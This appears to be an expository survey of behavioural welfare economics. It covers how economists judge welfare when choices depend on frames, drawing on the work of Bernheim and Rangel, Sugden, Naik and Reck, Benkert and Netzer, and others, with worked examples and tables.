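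These methods need values that are comparable across frames, as well as a view about which frame is likely to be correct. Doubling every number in the column for g would not change any choice the person makes in g. But with a weight of 0.7 on f, it would raise the average for z to 91 and the average for x only to 82, so the planner would switch from x to z. Adding 100 to every number in the column for g would not affect the weighted average's ranking, but it would change the worst cases to 100 for x and 70 for z, so a planner who looked only at worst cases would switch from z to x.

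A common way around this problem is to measure an option's value in each frame as the amount of money that would be just as good for the person. Naik and Reck explain that this works if there is a starting point at which she is equally well off whichever frame is correct, and if extra money from there does her as much good in one frame as in another. They find this plausible in some models of behaviour but not in all. For example, someone with an addiction might spend any extra money on the drug, which would make her worse off if the correct frame is the one in which she feels no craving. Naik and Reck don't claim to have solved the problem, and they compare it to the old dispute about whether one person's gain can outweigh another's loss.

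The assumption that one frame is correct may also be wrong. In some of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, every frame distorts the true ranking. If Bernheim is right that people construct their judgements when they choose, there may be no true ranking to find. Naik and Reck reply that a planner can also treat the weights as a philosophical judgement about how much each view of a person's welfare should count. The formula stays the same, but she could no longer set the weights using evidence about which frame is more likely to be correct.

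### Equal weights on each day

Equal weights can sometimes settle a conflict that Bernheim and Rangel left open. The woman in the earlier example can have a reward worth 10 today or one worth 15 tomorrow, and she counts future rewards at half their worth. Today, the rewards count for 10 and 7.5. If tomorrow she also counts past rewards at half, they will then count for 5 and 15. Adding the two days' values gives 15 for the sooner reward and 22.5 for the later one, so equal weights favor waiting.

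The later reward therefore ranks higher, as it does under the long-run criterion. Naik and Reck prove that this holds in general if every day on which she favours the present gets the same weight. The planner need not regard her impatience as a mistake, because it cancels out when each day's enjoyment counts in full from one perspective and at half from all the others.

This result depends on how she values the past, which no choice can reveal, because nobody can choose what happened yesterday. If she gave yesterday no weight, the totals for the two days would favour a reward of 7 tomorrow over one of 10 today, which is hard to accept. Naik and Reck's assumption avoids this, though they admit it is "philosophically confusing" to give someone preferences about consumption that she can no longer affect. They also note that equal weights would not be enough if people favoured the present more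 when young than when old.

### Choosing a default without knowing why people keep it

Employers often face the same problem when they set defaults. Suppose an employee's best option is worth $120 more to her than the default, but she keeps the default because she acts as if leaving it would cost her $200. If a share π of that cost is real, making her choose would change her welfare by 120 − 200π dollars. She gains $120 if none of the cost is real, loses $80 if all of it is, and breaks even when π is 0.6.

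Goldin and Reck prove that the best policy for a whole workforce depends just as much on π. If π is low enough for everyone, making people choose is best, unless they all have the same favourite option, which the employer can make the default. If π is high enough for everyone, making people choose is worse than any default. In their pension data, the dividing line was 8 per cent of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee. An employer would need to know whether the real trouble of choosing is worth more or less than that amount, which their method can't determine. The case for making people choose is also weaker if people misjudge what suits them when they choose for themselves.

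Thaler and Sunstein's rule of thumb, to pick the default that the fewest people leave, often works well when the apparent costs are mostly real. Goldin and Reck show that the rule is the best policy under fairly strict conditions, such as people's favourite options being spread symmetrically around the most common one. Outside those conditions it can fail, because it ignores everyone who would keep either default.

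Suppose 100 employees each face a real cost of $60 for leaving a default. Fifteen would leave default A and 25 would leave default B. The other 60 would keep either one, though B is worth $40 more to each of them. Counting choices again leads to the wrong answer. The rule selects A, which costs those 60 a total of $2,400 but saves the 25 who would have left B at most $1,500.

Naik and Reck suggest what a planner might do if she can't settle on a value of π. In their model, the fewest people opt out when the default is near the middle of what people are likely to want, while an extreme default makes almost everyone choose. If the planner's best guess about π favours making people choose, she should do so as long as she is fairly confident in that guess. Once she is uncertain enough, and judges each policy by its worst case, she should switch to the middle default. For example, making the employee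 with the $200 apparent cost choose gains her at least $10 if π is between 0.45 and 0.55, but she might lose $20 if π could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

This advice depends on how the planner describes the employee's reluctance to leave the default. Naik and Reck treat it as a possible cost of leaving. Salant and Rubinstein's shopper has a bonus for staying instead. The two descriptions predict exactly the same choices:

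| What the reluctance is | Her welfare if she keeps the default | Her welfare if she has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | $0 | $120 |
| A real $200 cost of leaving | $0 | −$80 |
| A real $200 benefit of staying | $200 | $120 |

A planner who can't decide between a mistake and a real cost, and who picks the option with the better worst case, will leave the default in place, because the worst case is $0 if the employee keeps the default and −$80 if she has to choose. If the planner can't decide between a mistake and a real benefit, the worst cases are $0 and $120, so the planner will make the employee choose. A planner who gives each possibility a weight of one half will make the employee choose under either description, and will expect her to gain $20.

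## The case that no frame is privileged

Naik and Reck's planner doesn't know which frame is correct, but she assumes that one of them is. The economist Robert Sugden thinks there may be no fact about which frame is correct. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Every student could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden agree that the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

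Some conflicts are easier to settle. Energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that an economist can reasonably call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks of them. There is no similar way to rank a mug against $5 without relying on what the person choosing thinks of them.

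### The inner rational agent

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Since people's choices conflict, they look to what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this kind of correction "preference purification". Infante and colleagues argue against it in steps:

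1. The corrected preferences must not depend on the frame. If they did, the planner would still have the conflict she started with.
2. They must be the person's own. A planner who had an objective measure of well-being could apply it directly, without asking what anyone would choose under ideal conditions.
3. Their consistency therefore can't come from an objective ranking such as price. It has to come from a way of reasoning that starts with what the person cares about and leads to the same ranking in every frame.
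4. Nobody has explained what this reasoning is, or why people should be capable of it. Psychologists explain the two values of the mug by what people pay attention to, since losing a mug is more striking than gaining one. This explanation doesn't require a correct value that something has distorted.

Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who purify preferences picture a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts how they are expressed in choices.

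Some psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic "System 1" from a slow, reflective "System 2". The automatic processes evolved first, and the reflective ones seem to help when the automatic ones run into difficulty. Infante and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect that System 2 could produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself, as it would have to if it were the inner agent.

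Hausman describes the missing reasoning more fully than most. He treats a preference as a judgement about which of two options is more valuable, all things considered. On this view, sound reasoning could not rank the mug both above and below $5. But it might not rank them at all, and Hausman accepts that sound reasoning need not produce a preference between every two options. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) also acknowledge in *On the Econ within* that he doesn't fully endorse behavioural welfare economics.

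### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Suppose Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. The manager has read Thaler and Sunstein and wants to know which Joe would choose if he made no errors. To answer this, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information anyone has ever published.

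SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But what he cares about may not determine how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth to him. He would then have no preference between cake and fruit, though he would still feel drawn to whichever was at the front, because he has Joe's feelings. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of reasoning by taking it, so his choice can depend on the frame even though he makes no errors of information or reasoning.

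If nothing SuperReasoner cares about favours either cake or fruit, any decision he makes between them would be arbitrary, and the manager could not learn from it what Joe wants. This would be true even if rationality required him to have a preference between any two options, and so to settle on one and stick to it.

A real case of someone settling a conflict in this way comes from Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for expected utility theory. He considered two choices between gambles:

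| Situation | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10%: $2,500,000; 89%: $500,000; 1%: nothing |
| 2 | 11%: $500,000; 89%: nothing | 10%: $2,500,000; 90%: nothing |

Savage was drawn to the first gamble in situation 1 and the second in situation 2, as many people are. His axioms rule out this pair of choices, because moving from situation 1 to situation 2 only removes an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 from both gambles. He then imagined the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets. In each situation, 89 of the tickets gave the same prize whichever gamble he took, so he considered only the other 11. He preferred $500,000 for certain to ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, so he switched to the first gamble in situation 2 and felt that he had corrected an error.

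Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had added a third choice to the two that conflicted, and used it to resolve the conflict because he felt more confident about it. They don't object to this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct resolution. Similarly, the experiments in which people revise their choices to make them consistent are evidence that people want consistency, but not that each person already had a ranking to return to.

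Some economists correct choices like Savage's with a formula. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using survey answers that violate expected utility theory. They fit a model in which the patient gives some probabilities too much or too little weight, then replace those weights with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues doubt that the weights represent an error. People who face Savage's gambles have just read that one outcome has a 1 per cent chance and would presumably say so if asked, so they don't have false beliefs about the probabilities, even though they choose as if they did.

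The doctor could still use the formula. She has to decide something, and she may want her decisions to follow a consistent theory. Infante and colleagues call this "regularisation" and don't object to it, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

### Bernheim's reply

Infante and colleagues described Bernheim and Rangel's framework as similar to preference purification, because it lets economists discard choices made with impaired reasoning. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) replies to Sugden's later book, *The Community of Advantage*. Bernheim's framework doesn't require true preferences, because P* can leave conflicting choices unresolved. If Joe knows what he is choosing wherever the cafeteria puts the food, both of his choices stay in the domain and P* does not rank cake and fruit. SuperReasoner's choices would give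 the same result, so the two sides agree on this example.

Sugden accepts much of this in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. He concedes that applying P* to conflicting choices does not involve an inner rational agent, and that his book was unfair to call the method "rather unhelpful". Sugden (2023) still lists Bernheim and Rangel, "with qualifications", among those who proposed behavioural welfare economics.

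They still disagree about which choices to discard. Sugden thinks it may be fine to discard Norma's misinformed choice between the boxes of fruit, but he objects to the study of compound interest, in which Bernheim and his colleagues trusted the valuations people gave when they saw the final payment rather than the interest rate. Investment firms use both descriptions. Sugden compares them to two languages, with compound interest as the rule for translating between them. Someone who can't translate may value the two assets differently, but that doesn't show which description misled her. He also doubts that ordinary investors first work out the final payment and then decide what it is worth to them now. If they don't, an economist can't isolate a factual error in the first step.

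Bernheim suggests a test that could separate the two descriptions. A person who sees only the interest rate might pay to learn the final payment, while one who sees the final payment might pay nothing to learn the rate. This would be evidence that people care about the payment and use the rate to work it out. Asking people what they expect to receive would also help. Norman, who expected $19 from an asset that pays $24, had a false belief about money, whichever description he preferred. Sugden's objection is much stronger for someone who had no particular sum in mind.

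### What remains of the other approaches

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020), a philosopher who accepts much of Sugden's critique, asks whether corrected preferences are meant to be real mental states or only hypothetical. If they are real, everyone who makes inconsistent choices is acting against a preference she already has, as a weak-willed person does. This is implausible for people who choose as Savage did. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants. Thoma imagines that she would no longer want to read if she knew everything anyone had published, but this would not show whether reading is good for her now.

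To avoid both problems, Thoma starts from people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste, health and cost. An option is better for Joe if it serves these desires better overall, whether or not he has ever weighed them. If he chooses the same option in every frame, this suggests his desires clearly favour it. If his choice changes and he hasn't misunderstood anything, his desires may be too vague to rank the options, and P* correctly leaves them unranked. Thoma concludes that the critique defeats approaches that claim to find a complete ranking behind inconsistent choices, but not Bernheim and Rangel's.

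Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters to them may depend on the frame as much as their choices do. Joe may care more about his health when he is looking at fruit. This is a bigger problem for the idea that fixed desires lie behind his choices than it is for P*. If his choices change along with his desires, P* ranks fewer options. An economist would be misled only if she had studied too few frames to see the change.

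Thoma's distinction can be extended to other approaches. Rubinstein and Salant look for a true ranking behind distorted choices, so they need a reason to believe the person has one. Naik and Reck need the same reason if their weights are probabilities that a frame is correct, but not if the weights express a value judgement. Advocates of the long-run criterion can't simply say that the earlier choice is what a person really wants, though they could defend the criterion on other grounds, such as the value of planning one's life. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence of purification, based on whether a person's attitudes fit together instead of on how she reasons. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but preferences for cake and for fruit may fit Joe's other attitudes equally well.

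Thoma also has a doubt about the approach she defends. The approach lets a planner overrule people who are wrong about how to get what they want, but not people who want things that are bad for them. She asks why respect for autonomy doesn't also require deference in the first case, if it does in the second.

### Judging menus by opportunity

Sugden's alternative is to judge the menu a person has instead of what she chooses from it. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can see that a larger pension would be better without knowing whether at 80 you will want to spend it on a cruise, nursing care or a home for stray dogs. He argues that having more opportunity is likewise in each person's interest. A menu that contains everything on another menu and something more gives her more opportunity, even if her choices from it would depend on the frame.

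He addresses this argument to citizens deciding what they want from markets and governments, not to a planner deciding what is good for them. But planners sometimes have to pick an option for someone, and the criterion can rarely help them. A planner choosing between cake and fruit for Joe is choosing between a menu with only cake and a menu with only fruit, and neither menu contains the other. The table compares the criterion with P* when every frame is in the domain, using Joe and the shopper who always chooses z over x.

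| Decision | P* | Opportunity criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Give the shopper x or z | z is better | no ranking |
| Give Joe cake or fruit | no ranking | no ranking |
| Put cake or fruit at the front | no ranking | no difference, because the menu is the same |
| Remove the cake that was at the front | no ranking | worse |

Thoma observes that the criterion ranks only sets of options. A doctor couldn't use it to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, even if the patient had always said the same thing in every frame. Thoma thinks Sugden's critique doesn't justify giving up so much, since P* survives that critique.

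The criterion is more useful for judging institutions. Sugden can't require that a market expand every person's menu, because one person's purchases may raise the prices that others pay. Instead, he considers every way a group could redistribute its members' goods among themselves. A market meets his criterion if, for each redistribution, the members could have reached the same result by trading at market prices, or the redistribution would leave one of them with something clearly worse than the market offered her. Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium meets this criterion. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's result about markets, his doesn't depend on which choices are in the domain.

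He also sketches a way to compare markets. Suppose an apple trades for one pear in one country and three in another, and for two once the countries trade freely. A woman with six pears in the first country could get six apples before, but now she can get only three. Her own options have shrunk, but people in the two countries can now trade with one another, so opportunity has increased by Sugden's measure.

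People don't always want more opportunity. The woman who committed to a smaller reward so that she couldn't take tomorrow's treat chose to have fewer options, and the criterion counts this as a loss. Sugden admits that his book may have been too casual in doubting how often people recognise such problems in themselves. He accepts rules that correct errors people acknowledge. For example, most of us would admit that we don't read all of an insurance contract, so we might want a regulator to make companies display the important clauses. Sunstein defends fuel-economy standards by arguing that drivers neglect running costs, but Sugden replies that this argument can't persuade drivers who believe they already consider those costs.

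### When the frame affects the person

P* and the opportunity criterion both ignore the frame when comparing how well off people are. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, argue that this can be a mistake. They count moods, aspirations and even health as frames. These affect both what a person does and how good her life is, and her own actions can change them.

In one of their examples, a person's health depends on whether she smokes:

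| | In good health | In poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | −1 |
| Smokes | 2 | 0 |

If she takes her health as given, smoking makes her better off by 1, whether her health is good or poor. She therefore smokes in both frames, and P* ranks smoking above not smoking. But smoking leads to poor health and not smoking to good health, so the outcomes that can last are worth 0 if she smokes and 1 if she doesn't. The P* ranking is wrong here even though her choices don't conflict.

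Bernheim has two possible answers. If the chooser doesn't realise that smoking will damage her health, she misunderstands her options, and the economist can exclude her choices. The economist could also treat her future health as part of what she chooses rather than part of the frame. Either answer would deal with this example, but both require the economist to know how smoking affects health. The effect may be much harder to establish for moods or aspirations.

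In a second example, a person with low aspirations gets 1 from keeping her present way of life and 0 from changing it. With high aspirations, she gets 0 from keeping it and 2 from changing it. Keeping it leads to low aspirations and changing it leads to high ones, so she could settle into either way of life, but the new one is worth more. P* doesn't rank the two. Dalton and Ghosal think a policy that raised her aspirations could make her better off, whereas under P* a change of frame alone is never clearly a gain.

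They also prove that the actions that come out best when these effects count are unimprovable under P* if one condition holds. Whenever one lasting combination of action and frame is at least as good as another, its action must also be at least as good as the other's action when both are judged in the first combination's frame. The aspirations example meets this condition. The smoking example doesn't, because a person in good health would get more from smoking, even though not smoking leads to the better outcome.

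Changing the frame would not help the smoker, since she smokes in either one. Dalton and Ghosal suggest helping her to take the effect on her health into account. If she does so with probability α, not smoking gains her 1 with that probability and costs her 1 otherwise. Its expected advantage is

α − (1 − α),

so she stops smoking if α is more than a half. They warn that a planner who doesn't know a person's preferences, or how her actions affect her, could make matters worse by changing the frame or by restricting her choices.

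These recommendations depend on comparing how well off she is in different frames, which her choices can't reveal. Adding 10 to both numbers in the poor-health column wouldn't change any of her choices, but smoking would then lead to the better life. Dalton and Ghosal acknowledge that economists can't observe such frames and their effects directly or infer them from choices, and suggest looking for evidence in psychology and neuroscience.

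## Whether choice data can reveal which frame to trust

An economist who can't tell which frame to trust might use choice data to look for a rule that predicts what a person chooses in every frame, then infer from the rule what the person wants. Bernheim gives an example in which this fails even though everyone agrees on the rule. Each option has two scores, s and u. The person rejects any option whose u falls below a threshold and chooses the remaining option with the highest s.

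The economists Norman and Norma disagree about what u and s measure. Norman thinks u measures how good an option is for the person choosing, and s measures how much it stands out. On his reading, the person takes the most eye-catching option that is good enough. Norma thinks the reverse, so on her reading the person takes the best of the options they notice.

Suppose the options are three hotels, and the threshold depends on which website she uses:

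| Hotel | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 3 |

On one website the threshold is 1, so all three hotels pass and she chooses as if she ranked them a, b, c. On the other it is 2, so she takes a only if nothing else is available and chooses as if she ranked them b, c, a. Norman trusts the website with the higher threshold because it keeps her away from a, which he thinks is the worst hotel for her. Norma trusts the one with the lower threshold because, in Norma's view, the person notices every hotel there and takes the best. More bookings would not show which of them is right, since both expect the same bookings.

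Their daughter Felicity thinks they are both wrong. In her view, s and u are two aims the person struggles to reconcile. The two aims rank the hotels in opposite orders, so she can't name a best hotel without deciding how much each aim should count.

### Working back from a model of behaviour

Norman and Norma disagree about how the person's true ranking leads to her choices. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) examines what an economist could learn if she had already settled that question.

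Rubinstein and Salant assume that a person has a true ranking, R, of a finite set of options, with no ties. In each frame f she chooses as if she were following a full ranking, which may differ from R. A model of behaviour specifies that ranking, d(R, f), for every possible R and every frame. After observing her choices in some frames, the economist keeps as candidates for R only the rankings that, under the model, would produce all of those choices.

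Frame f is at least as good as frame g if, for every menu and under every remaining candidate, the person's choice in f is at least as good for her as her choice in g. A frame is optimal if it is at least as good as all the others. The economist may be able to identify an optimal frame while several candidates remain, as long as the same frame is best under all of them. Benkert and Netzer also assume that, for each possible true ranking, at least one frame leaves it undistorted, though that frame may differ between rankings.

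They then prove that choices in enough frames reveal an optimal frame exactly when no other ranking would have produced the same choices in every frame. In symbols, for every ranking R′ other than R, there must be a frame f with

d(R, f) ≠ d(R′, f).

If this condition holds, an economist who has observed the person's choices in every frame knows R, and any frame that leaves R undistorted is optimal. Suppose instead that R and R′ produce the same choices in every frame. For each ranking, some frame causes no mistakes if that ranking is true, so an optimal frame must cause none either. In the optimal frame, the person would therefore follow R if R is true and R′ if R′ is true. But then her choices in that frame would distinguish the two rankings, which contradicts the assumption.

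### A search engine and a list

One of Benkert and Netzer's models meets this condition. A search engine displays four products, two on each page. The shopper looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available, and takes the best product she finds on the page where she stops. The frame is the pair of products on the first page. Suppose her true ranking is c, a, b, d.

With a and b on the first page, the shopper chooses as if she ranked the products a, b, c, d. The economist can learn only from choices between products on the same page, so she infers that a is better than b and c is better than d. That leaves 6 of the 24 possible rankings. Next the economist puts a and d on the first page, and the shopper chooses as if she ranked the products a, d, c, b. So a is better than d, and c is better than b. Four rankings remain, all with a and c as the top two. The optimal frame therefore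 puts a and c on the first page, although the economist still doesn't know which of them is better.

If the domain contained all six possible first pages, P* would not rank any products, because any product beats any other when it is on the first page and the other is on the second. An economist who knows how the shopper searches could still infer the whole true ranking from the same choices, because every two products share a page in some frame.

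In another of their models, the shopper reads a list of the four products and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is, she goes back and takes the best. The frame is now the order of the list. Suppose her true ranking is still c, a, b, d, and only c and a are good enough. If the list is alphabetical, she chooses as if she ranked the products a, c, b, d, and if c comes before a, she chooses according to her true ranking. In every order she takes whichever of a and c comes first, so nobody can learn from her choices which of the two she prefers. That is all the economist needs to know to pick the best order. P* does as well as the model here, since it ranks every pair except a and c.

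The list model has a property that Benkert and Netzer call frame cancellation. Distorting a ranking as frame f would, and then distorting the result as frame g would, gives the same ranking as g alone:

d(d(R, f), g) = d(R, g).

They prove that if a model has this property, no amount of choice data can rule out any frame as worse than another. The ranking that a person follows in frame f could be her true ranking, because it would lead to the choices she actually makes in every frame. In that case, f causes no mistakes. The property also holds for someone who always accepts the default when there are two options, so an employer can't learn from such employees' choices alone which pension default suits them.

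Even when choices can reveal an optimal frame, the economist may need to observe choices under many frames. Two or three frames are enough for the search engine, however many products there are. But Benkert and Netzer construct a model in which she might have to observe choices under 23 frames when there are four options, and under 119 when there are five.

They also consider an economist who isn't sure which model is right. Suppose a person chooses x in frame f and y in frame g. Under one model, choices in f follow the person's true ranking and choices in g reverse it, so x is better and f is the frame to trust. Under the other, the frames' roles are swapped, so y is better and g is the frame to trust. Unless the economist can rule out one of the models, she is in the same position as Norman and Norma, as are engineers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour.

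### The same choices under different models

Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who chooses among a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. On Mondays she chooses as if she ranked them c, a, b, and on Fridays as if she ranked them a, c, b. P* ranks a and c above b, but does not rank a against c.

Suppose she reads down the list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is, and that her standards vary from day to day. On Mondays she passes over a and takes c, so a must fall short of her standards and c must be better than a. She also takes a over b on Mondays, even though a falls short, so a must be better than b. Her true ranking can only be c, a, b. She takes a on Fridays because her standards are lower then, so the economist should trust her Monday choices.

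Now suppose she reads the list from the bottom up. On Fridays she passes over c and takes a, so by the same reasoning a must be better than c. The only true ranking that fits is a, c, b, and the economist should trust Fridays. The table adds the hypothesis about small errors that Rubinstein and Salant applied to the ranking of political parties:

| Assumed way of choosing | Possible true rankings | Day to trust |
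|---|---|---|
| Reads down and takes the first good-enough option | c, a, b | Monday |
| Reads up and takes the first good-enough option | a, c, b | Friday |
| Sometimes swaps neighbours in her true ranking | c, a, b or a, c, b | unknown |

Choices can refute some models. Suppose someone proposes that she reads down the list but takes the last option when nothing is good enough. Her choice of c on Mondays would then mean that neither a nor b was good enough, so she would take b when only those two were available, but she takes a. Rubinstein and Salant rightly regard the possibility of such tests as an advantage of their approach. But all three models in the table fit her choices, and they lead to different conclusions about which day to trust. An economist who trusts Mondays because the person reads downwards is therefore relying on an assumption about which way she reads.

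### A model of attention against P*

P* avoids this dependence on a model, but a model can also imply that a ranking in P* is the wrong way round. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay study people who notice only some of the options on a menu and choose the best of those. To draw conclusions from choices in such a case, suppose that removing an option the person has overlooked does not change which of the others she notices. Here is an example with four options and no change of frame:

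| Menu | She chooses |
|---|---|
| {w, y, z} | y |
| {w, y} | w |
| {w, x, z} | z |
| {w, z} | w |
| {x, y} and {w, x, y} | x |
| {x, y, z} and {w, x, y, z} | z |

From the other three pairs, she chooses x over w, y over z and z over x.

Four menus contain both x and y, and she takes y from none of them, so x P* y. The attention model implies the opposite. Removing z from {w, y, z} changes her choice from y to w. If she had overlooked z, removing it would have changed nothing, so she must have noticed z and preferred y. Similarly, removing x from {w, x, z} changes her choice from z to w, so she must prefer z to x. Together these imply that she prefers y to x, and that she never takes y when x is available because she doesn't notice y.

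All eleven choices fit a true ranking of y, z, x, w if she overlooks y whenever x is on the menu and notices only w in the pairs {w, y} and {w, z}.

Bernheim could reply that overlooking an option is a characterisation failure, and exclude the choices it affects. That would remove all four menus containing both x and y. P* would no longer contain the mistake, but it couldn't rank y above x either, because no remaining choice compares them. The economist would also need evidence that the person overlooked y, because someone who noticed every option but weighed them differently depending on what else was on the menu could have made all eleven choices. In her case, excluding the four menus would discard informed choices.

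### Keeping the choices that agree

Some economists try to avoid models of this kind. As Bernheim and Rangel observe, these economists discard choices until the rest are consistent with each other, then treat the remaining choices as evidence of what the person really wants.

But any small enough set of choices is consistent, because a single choice has nothing to conflict with. When the man orders salad at one o'clock and a sandwich at four, the economist can remove the conflict by dropping either order. With more frames, there are more ways to do this. In the earlier example of the four flats, P* ranked no pair after the fifth presentation, so in every pair each flat had been chosen over the other at least once. By keeping one choice from each of the six pairs, an economist could support any of the 24 possible rankings without inconsistency.

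She could instead look for the ranking that agrees with the most choices. Rubinstein and Salant mention such a proposal by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, who measure how far a person's choices are from following each ranking and select the closest. With five presentations and six pairs, there are 30 choices between two flats. The ranking a, b, c, d agrees with 20 of them, more than any other. But this method has the same weakness as following the more common choice, since reprinting the fourth presentation in four new typefaces would make d, a, b, c the closest ranking.

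Even if someone's choices agree across all frames, they may not reveal what is good for her. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who knows what would make her happy but always chooses what makes her least happy, perhaps because she follows a rule of thumb unrelated to her desires. Her choices never conflict, so P* ranks all her options, but in the reverse order of how happy they would make her. In a milder example, someone choosing between job candidates takes the top file from an alphabetical pile. An observer might conclude that she prefers candidate A to candidate B, though she hasn't read either file. Reordering the pile would reveal her rule, but no new frame would reveal the first person's rule, because she follows it in every frame.

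### Evidence other than choices

Benkert and Netzer think that a model of behaviour usually has to come from evidence other than the choices themselves, such as records of where people look or which web pages they open. Such evidence could settle some of the disputes above. An eye-tracker could show whether the person with the Monday and Friday choices reads up or down the list. If the hotel guest never opens the pages of hotels with a low u, Norma is probably right that u measures how much a hotel stands out. If she reads them and moves on, Norman's interpretation is more plausible. Tests of understanding help when the dispute is about a false belief.

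Norman and Norma could also ask people how satisfied they are. If the answers rose with u and were unrelated to s, Norman would have a good case. Bernheim expects them to rise with both, because attractive options tend to stand out. He also doubts that people report their feelings accurately. In pilot surveys he ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but many rated times in their past that low. He would use such reports, along with physical measurements, only to predict what people would choose if they understood their options.

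How long people take to choose also provides evidence, because they usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, use this to estimate how many people would truly prefer each of two options when every available frame favours one or the other. They assume that the two frames push a truly indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions, and that people who go along with a frame decide equally fast in either one if their preference feels equally strong. An indifferent person should then take the same time to go along with either frame.

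Suppose 40 out of 100 people decline a vaccination when declining is the default, and 20 out of 100 decline when accepting is the default. The share who truly prefer to decline should be between 20 and 40 per cent. If 30 people decline within five seconds under the first default, and 70 accept within five seconds under the second, five seconds is the time an indifferent person would take. The 30 who declined that quickly truly prefer to decline. They match the 30 who had not accepted within five seconds under the second default, so the estimate is 30 per cent.

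Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech, in which about 600 people said whether they would get vaccinated against COVID-19. The default was to decline for some participants and to accept for others, and the rest had no default.

| Measure | Share declining |
|---|---|
| Default is to decline | 34.2% |
| Default is to accept | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
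| Estimate from response times | 33.8% |
| Average of the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Estimate from people who chose against the default | 31.5% |

The last estimate uses Goldin and Reck's method and assumes that people who follow the default have the same preferences as those who don't. The estimate based on response times came closest to the share with no default, and it also did so in 57 per cent of 5,000 simulated samples drawn from the same data.

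This evidence is encouraging but weak. If the three groups were of equal size, the gap of 3.9 percentage points between the two defaults has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the default may have had little effect to correct. The test also treats the choices people made without a default as the truth. Someone who doubts that required choice is a neutral frame, or that neutral frames deserve trust, has no reason to be persuaded by a method that predicts those choices from response times.

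Brain measurements have a similar limit. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that they can separate two models that fit the same choices, provided the models imply different brain activity, but that no measurement can determine what should count as welfare. A scan might show that the hotel guest's u score follows her visual attention, which would support Norma, or that she responds to s and u as two separate goals, as Felicity suspects. In the second case, Felicity would be right about how the guest decides, but she would still need an argument about what is good for the guest to say which website to trust.

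## How much of a ranking survives in real data

An economist who can't establish which frame to trust can keep all of them and use whatever P* still ranks. In the example of the four flats, five presentations removed every comparison, but that example was built to produce conflict. Finding out how much real people's choices conflict requires data.

### Payment plans and groceries

Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calculated P* from two existing datasets of choices. One comes from a laboratory experiment by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, in which 102 students chose how to receive €48 over the next nine months. The payment plans came in two sets, one with two instalments and one with three. Each set had four plans, with increasing instalments, decreasing instalments, equal instalments, or most of the money paid at the end. Each student chose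 from every menu of two, three or four plans within each set, for a total of 22 choices.

The other data set records the groceries that 1,193 people living alone bought over ten years. A shopper's menu is every bundle she could have bought with the money she spent, at the prices she faced. Bouacida and Martin compare only the 120 bundles that each shopper bought, which gives 7,140 pairs to rank.

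The revealed preferences of 53 per cent of the students and all of the shoppers contained a cycle. For example, someone might choose one plan over another from a small menu and do the reverse from a larger one. The results below cover only the people with cycles, who were 54 students and all the shoppers.

Bouacida and Martin also calculated the transitive core, a relation proposed by Hiroki Nishimura. It keeps a revealed preference for x over y only if everything revealed preferred to x is also revealed preferred to y, and x is revealed preferred to everything that y is revealed preferred to. In these data, it never ranks a pair that P* leaves unranked.

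To measure how precise each relation is, they count the options it leaves unimprovable on each menu. They summarise the counts with an index devised by the economist Reinhard Selten,

r − a,

where r is the share of choices that a theory predicts correctly, and a is the share of the menu that the theory allows a person to choose. P* never overrules a choice, so r is 1 here. On a menu of four, the index is 0.75 if only one option is unimprovable and 0 if all four are.

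| Measure | Plans, P* | Plans, transitive core | Groceries, P* | Groceries, transitive core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked | 80% | 76% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Unimprovable options per menu | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| People for whom the relation has a cycle | 0% | 0% | 19% | 0% |

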